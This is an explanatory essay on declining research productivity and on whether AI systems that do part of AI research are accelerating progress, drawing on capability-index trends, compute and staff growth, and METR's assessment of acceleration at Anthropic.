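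Tabarrok doubts that the burden of knowledge explains much of the decline in growth per researcher, because a new theory can make old learning unnecessary. Astronomers once had to master the circles within circles of Ptolemy's earth-centred system, but Copernicus and his successors made most of that knowledge obsolete. Such a clean break is unusual, however. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, and the inventor of a new theory usually has to know the old one.

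Tools also spare researchers a lot of learning. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, just as a programmer can write software without understanding how a factory makes chips. In these cases, specialisation can make research easier by letting people use other experts' knowledge without joining their teams.

Tabarrok also suggests that researchers may instead be older and teams larger because funders and reviewers favour established scientists and safe projects that need a lot of labour. If so, the trends in academic careers reflect badly designed institutions, which governments and universities could reform. Patent teams have grown too, and academic customs influence them less, so institutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But age and team size alone can't show how much each cause contributes.

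### Teams and references in AI research

Harrison applied two of these indicators to artificial intelligence. He collected 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, mostly to keep changes in publishing standards from affecting the comparison. He added 1,422 arXiv papers with more than 15 citations. The journal data run from 1983 to 2023, and the arXiv data start in 2012.

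| Indicator | Result for AI research |
|---|---|
| Authors per paper | rose in both groups, faster on arXiv |
| References per paper | rose in both groups, faster on arXiv |
| Age at first publication | not measured |
| Specialisation | not measured |

Both indicators moved as the burden-of-knowledge hypothesis predicts, as they had in earlier studies of mathematics and economics. Those studies provide stronger evidence because they covered only authors' first publications and also measured age and specialisation. Without the restriction to first publications, the rise seen in AI could reflect a growing share of papers by senior researchers with many collaborators. Harrison estimated a probability of about 80% that the trends would hold under that restriction, but did not test this.

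The choice of papers also limits the result. The 12 publications include general venues such as the AAAI conference but not NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, because the data contained too few of its early papers. Recent arXiv papers have had less time to collect citations, so those that pass the citation threshold are more exceptional than the older ones. If exceptional papers tend to have larger teams, some of the steep rise on arXiv comes from this selection.

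Aaron Scher, a commenter, objected that AI students now have to publish more papers and may collaborate to do so. Suppose 100 researchers each work on one two-author paper a year and produce 50 papers. Later, each works on two four-author papers a year, and they still produce 50. The average team has doubled in size, but papers per researcher haven't changed. Scher also suspected that AI papers were increasing faster than AI researchers, which would suggest that ideas were getting easier to find, though he gave no figures.

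Harrison conceded that he had worded his conclusion too strongly and called his results a weak update on a fairly strong prior belief. That description is fair because the data show that AI papers have more authors and longer reference lists, but they don't measure how much each paper advanced the field.

### Agreement and conflict with the case studies

The surge and fall in breakthrough patents fits the case studies quite well. A new field such as personal computing produced many important inventions at first and fewer as it matured. Fort and colleagues make the same comparison with the industry results of Bloom and colleagues. Fort and colleagues' data also include the new fields that a study of one product leaves out, which may be why patents per dollar rose overall.

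The decline in chips appears only in percentage terms, so it doesn't conflict with the patent results either. Transistors added per researcher rose, and so did patents per dollar.

Drug approvals are harder to reconcile with the rise in patents. Like patents, they count separate inventions, but approvals per unit of research effort fell 5-fold between 1970 and 2014. Regulators require evidence that a drug is safe and works, whereas a patent only has to describe something new, useful and not obvious. Patents may have become easier to obtain relative to usable products, or drug research may be a less productive field than computing.

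Drug research may also now produce a different kind of innovation. Fort and colleagues cite Teng, who finds that chemists discover new functional groups (the parts of a molecule that determine how it reacts) less often than they used to. New drugs that combine known groups have made up for this. Counting new functional groups would therefore show a decline that doesn't appear when counting new combinations.

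Growth in team size could distort measures of research effort in machine learning. Besiroglu counted each author in a sub-field once, so researchers who joined more papers did not inflate his figures. But if larger teams include people who contribute little and would not have been listed as authors before, the number of authors rises faster than real effort, and part of the measured decline in benchmark progress per researcher comes from a change in who gets credit.

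## Machine learning since 2020, measured against people, compute and money

Besiroglu's estimate that machine-learning research productivity fell by 4% to 26% a year uses data up to about 2020. Since then, the leading laboratories have multiplied their staff and computing power, and AI systems have started to do part of the research. Single benchmarks are poor measures of progress over these years because many saturate soon after release. Updating the estimate requires a measure of progress that still works after individual benchmarks saturate, and a measure of effort that counts computing power and AI systems' work as well as staff.

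### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They assume that one number can describe each model's capability and another each benchmark's difficulty, much as chess ratings can describe both players and puzzles. Each benchmark also has a number for how quickly its scores rise as models improve.

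A benchmark can only distinguish between models whose capability is near its difficulty. Models far below that level score no better than guessing, and models far above it score close to 100%. Suppose three models, each better than the last by the same amount, take an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 4.

| Model | Capability | Score on easy test | Score on hard test |
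|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Second | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 98% | 50% |

Progress seems to slow on the easy test, where the gain falls from 38 percentage points to 10, and to speed up on the hard test, where it rises from 10 to 38. On the common scale, the two steps are equal. The common scale works only if enough models take more than one test, because otherwise there is no way to tell how much harder the second test is than the first.

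Ho and colleagues combined around 40 benchmarks to estimate the capabilities of around 200 models. In simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. They acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies what a model can do, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them better overall.

The index also needs a steady supply of harder tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual format of short, text-only, easily graded questions as obsolete, and its replacements take more time and money to build. If new tests arrive too slowly, the best models will be hard to tell apart on the index, just as they are on a single saturated benchmark.

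### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster. It also finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

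The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI compared how well several curves fit four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fit those three best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

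The acceleration may therefore come from one productive new method, much as deep learning once sped up progress in computer vision. The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain because Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, which leaves little more than a year of good data for the slower period.

More recent scores show no sign of a slowdown. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, lists a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023. If the index rose by 8 points a year until April 2024, it has since risen by an average of almost 17 points a year.

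### What a point means

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a year's gain of 15 points is three quarters of the gap between those two models. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 does not mean a model is 15% more capable than one with 130. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points.

The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 115 to 130. The modelling assumptions determine which steps count as equal. Any claim of acceleration therefore depends on those assumptions, since a different scale could stretch or shrink the later steps.

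Points on the index can be converted into training compute, the computation used to train a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, or 15 points when it grows tenfold. One point therefore corresponds to about 17% more training compute, wherever on the scale it falls. Because a steady number of points per year is like a steady percentage gain, the index can stand in for proportional progress, as transistor counts do for chips.

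### How fast effort has grown

Cunningham and colleagues collect public estimates for each input to AI research. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Those totals include salespeople and lawyers, and few laboratories publish researcher numbers separately. If the number of researchers grew more slowly than the number of other staff, the totals overstate the growth of human research effort.

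Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Public data on individual models have been scarce since 2024, so the compute estimates are weakest for the years in which the index accelerated.

Final training runs use only a small part of research compute. They accounted for 10% of OpenAI's in 2024, according to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The rest went to experiments, including training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. No data series shows how experiment compute has grown, so Cunningham and colleagues use growth in the total number of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, as a proxy.

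A newer input is the computing that AI systems use when they write code or run experiments for their developers. No laboratory publishes how much it spends on this, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure doesn't show the size of the share, which could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%.

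Spending could combine all these inputs in a single measure, but there is no public series of research budgets over time. Revenue has grown about threefold a year, but it is a poor substitute for budget data because investors finance much of what the laboratories spend.

Even a complete series of budgets would need a price index, and none fits AI research, where the price of computing falls but wages do not. Suppose a laboratory's budget triples in a year, with a third spent on salaries and the rest on computing, while wages rise by 10% and the price of computing falls by 30%. Dividing the budget by the wage, as Bloom and colleagues do, gives a 2.7-fold rise in effort. Dividing it by an index of both prices gives a 3.7-fold rise.

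### Returns rose while research productivity fell

If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, or by 0.7 powers of ten, the index gained about 11 points per tenfold rise in compute before April 2024 (8 ÷ 0.7) and about 21 afterwards (15 ÷ 0.7). The table repeats the calculation for other measures of effort. The staff figure is the middle of the reported range, and the spending figure assumes that budgets grew as fast as revenue.

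| Measure of effort | Assumed growth per year | Points per tenfold rise in effort, before April 2024 | The same, after April 2024 | Research productivity after two years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.5-fold | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Spending | 3-fold | 17 | 31 | 21 |
| AI chips | 3.3-fold | 15 | 29 | 17 |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 11 | 21 | 8 |

Like r, the two middle columns compare growth in capability with growth in effort. By that measure, returns to research effort nearly doubled. Research productivity, shown in the last column, fell by at least 70% in two years, even though progress sped up.

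For research productivity not to have fallen over those two years, effort could have grown by at most 37% a year. Every estimate of growth in staff or computing power is higher than that. The 2020 finding of falling research productivity therefore still holds, and the decline is steeper than the one Besiroglu measured. Part of the difference comes from counting the staff of a few young companies instead of all the authors in a sub-field.

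The rise in returns is less certain because the table assumes that effort grew at a constant rate, which makes the rise the same in every row. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to fourfold a year after April 2024, the later figure would be 25 points per tenfold rise instead of 21. If growth sped up to tenfold a year, the figure would be 15. Compute growth would have had to reach about 20-fold a year to cancel the whole rise in returns, which is unlikely when the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year.

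For staff, a much smaller change in growth rate would be enough. If the number of staff doubled each year before April 2024 and tripled each year afterwards, both within the reported range, the gain per tenfold rise in staff went up only from 27 points to 31. The claim that each increase in computing power now yields more AI progress is therefore better supported than the same claim about staff.

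### Better algorithms or more computing power

Capability can rise because laboratories train models on more computers or because better methods get more from the same computers. Ho and colleagues separated these two causes by combining the trend in capability scores with data on training compute. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

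Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, which differ widely. One gives a threefold yearly improvement for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. For comparison, the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

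Gundlach and colleagues find that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest ones. If they are right, computing power and better methods are not fully separate causes of progress, because some of the measured algorithmic progress appears only when laboratories have enough chips to train at large scale. Measured algorithmic progress would then have been smaller if the supply of chips had stopped growing.

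If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and algorithms account for about 41% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve sixfold, their share is 53%. Estimates of algorithmic improvement range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold, which puts the share between 36% and 59%, so the evidence does not show whether algorithms or compute contributes more.

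If each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 15 points to the index, a 15-fold yearly rise should add about 18 points a year, not far from the recent pace. But the earlier pace of 8 points a year would need only a 3.4-fold yearly rise, less than training compute alone is thought to have contributed. Either the early scores are inaccurate or the effective compute needed to gain a point has changed. Either way, the 90% acceleration is an unreliable basis for exact claims about returns.

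### The price of a score

Counting only training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses each time it answers. Reasoning models use far more computation per answer than earlier models did. If a developer gets a higher score by increasing it, a calculation based on training compute will count the gain as an improvement in algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues reported in November 2025 that a given benchmark score becomes cheaper to reach each year, while running the benchmarks with the best models becomes more expensive. The first trend is progress per dollar at a fixed level, which helps a company that wants to automate a task AI can already do. The second is the cost of advancing the frontier. Semiconductors followed a similar pattern, in which a chip with a given number of transistors became cheaper while factories for the newest chips became more expensive.

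A benchmark with a small fixed budget also understates progress if newer models can make better use of a large budget than older ones. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post from METR researchers, gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars of work, but AI agents spend at most a few dollars per attempt. In another test, of research-engineering tasks, the researchers expected scores to level off as they allowed more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

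### When AI systems do the research

In all the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, people did the research, so research effort could grow only as fast as companies hired and paid more researchers. AI systems could change this, because better software can itself do more research.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same computers do twice as much of it. Research effort S then grows in proportion to technology A, and the idea production function becomes

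growth rate of A = a × A^λ × A^(−β) = a × A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%.

Research productivity falls in both cases. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles effort, so even in the first case progress per unit of effort drops by 43% while the field accelerates. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the human effort behind each improvement can fall as the machine effort rises.

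Erdil and colleagues estimated r for software, with values such as 0.83 for chess and 1.4 for computer vision. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether research done by AI systems would accelerate or slow down.

The threshold is also higher if experiments need chips that AI systems cannot produce. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research costs and experiments for the rest, and the number of chips is fixed. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, a 1% increase in labour raises total research effort by about a third of 1%, in line with labour's share of costs, so doubling AI labour raises effort by only 26%. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 3.

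This calculation assumes that extra labour can partly replace experiments, for example because careful planning can prevent a failed run. If labour can't replace experiments at all, any added AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite tried to measure how far one input can replace the other, but its results were inconclusive.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

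Cunningham and colleagues allow AI systems to become more capable as well as more numerous. They ask whether capability would keep accelerating if the supply of people and computers stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

where 6.5 is the number of points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives r = 1. Each index point then has to raise effective research effort by at least 15%.

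Cunningham and colleagues use reported gains in engineers' productivity to estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product on the left about 0.6. At that value, AI still speeds up research, but each round of improvement leads to a smaller one unless people or computers are added from outside. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seemed to be strengthening.

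They call this a rough calculation, and it depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The table changes only that rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

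The loop is already close to the threshold under the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues, and past it under the tenfold estimate. But research effort may have grown more than threefold a year, especially if coding agents' work is counted. If effort also grew sixfold, r would be 1 again and the required gain would return to 15%. The public data don't support a confident answer either way.

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that step 100 times more efficient cuts the total cost by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They also warn that AI systems could improve quickly at narrow, easily checked tasks such as optimising code without becoming much more useful in the rest of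 the economy.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay before an improvement speeds up research. A laboratory has to test a better model, deploy it and let its researchers use it before it can help build the next one. Even a strong feedback loop could therefore take time to show up in the record of progress.

### Measurements from the laboratories

Laboratories have begun to publish their own measures of how much AI contributes to their work. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each its Claude models did. Globaia reports that the share Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude counted as leading a task when it took a general request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result. No task was fully automated.

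Anthropic used Claude to make these ratings and compared them with ratings by its staff. Claude's ratings matched the staff's exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly 35% of the time. The ratings thus seem no less reliable than human judgement, but the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If those tasks once took a quarter of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would get through their work only a third faster. Any further gain would have to come from tasks on which Claude assists.

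Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers who reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a figure of about fourfold from Anthropic. In informal polls in October 2026, some Anthropic employees put it as high as 12-fold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

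Under the cost-share rule, if labour makes up a third of a company's research costs, quadrupling what each person gets done raises the company's total research effort only about 1.6-fold.

The volume of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher achieves more than twice as much, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR researchers disagree, and this is a strong assumption, since coding agents can produce needlessly long code with almost no effort from the person who asks for it.

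### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers saw internal benchmark scores, data on computing and staff, and results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion is taken from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes the assessment at length.

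The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold acceleration with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year in both periods, the gain per tenfold rise in compute went from about 21 points to about 41.

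METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It found that AI mainly assisted researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no clear sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress within a year, but its view of those limits changed several times during the work.

These findings came after the September calculation by Cunningham and colleagues and use data that it lacked. The two are not fully independent, because Cunningham also co-wrote METR's assessment. A doubling of speed is consistent with the earlier conclusion that the loop could not sustain itself, because Anthropic kept adding computers throughout and a self-sustaining loop has to keep accelerating without added computers.

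Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors move faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

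In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The case for doubt

One objection is that the result depends on the choice of company. When METR added models from other laboratories, the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR says the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025 and then caught up. But it may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would have inflated the starting point.

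The acceleration may also be overstated. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Thezvi grants that someone who looked only at released models could find a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

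Todd raised that possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, soon after Mythos was released. He noted that it was only one data point and that Anthropic might have achieved it with an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not keep repeating. METR's finding on training compute weakens this explanation, but the public cannot examine the data behind that finding.

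Writers at Scheme, whose response Globaia summarises, point out that METR's data fit a one-off jump as well as they fit a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the jump came from one bigger training run, they put the true speed-up at 1.2- to 1.5-fold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more weight to the loop and estimates that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7-fold. 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the current pace continues, or four to five years in the AI Futures Project's model of the loop.
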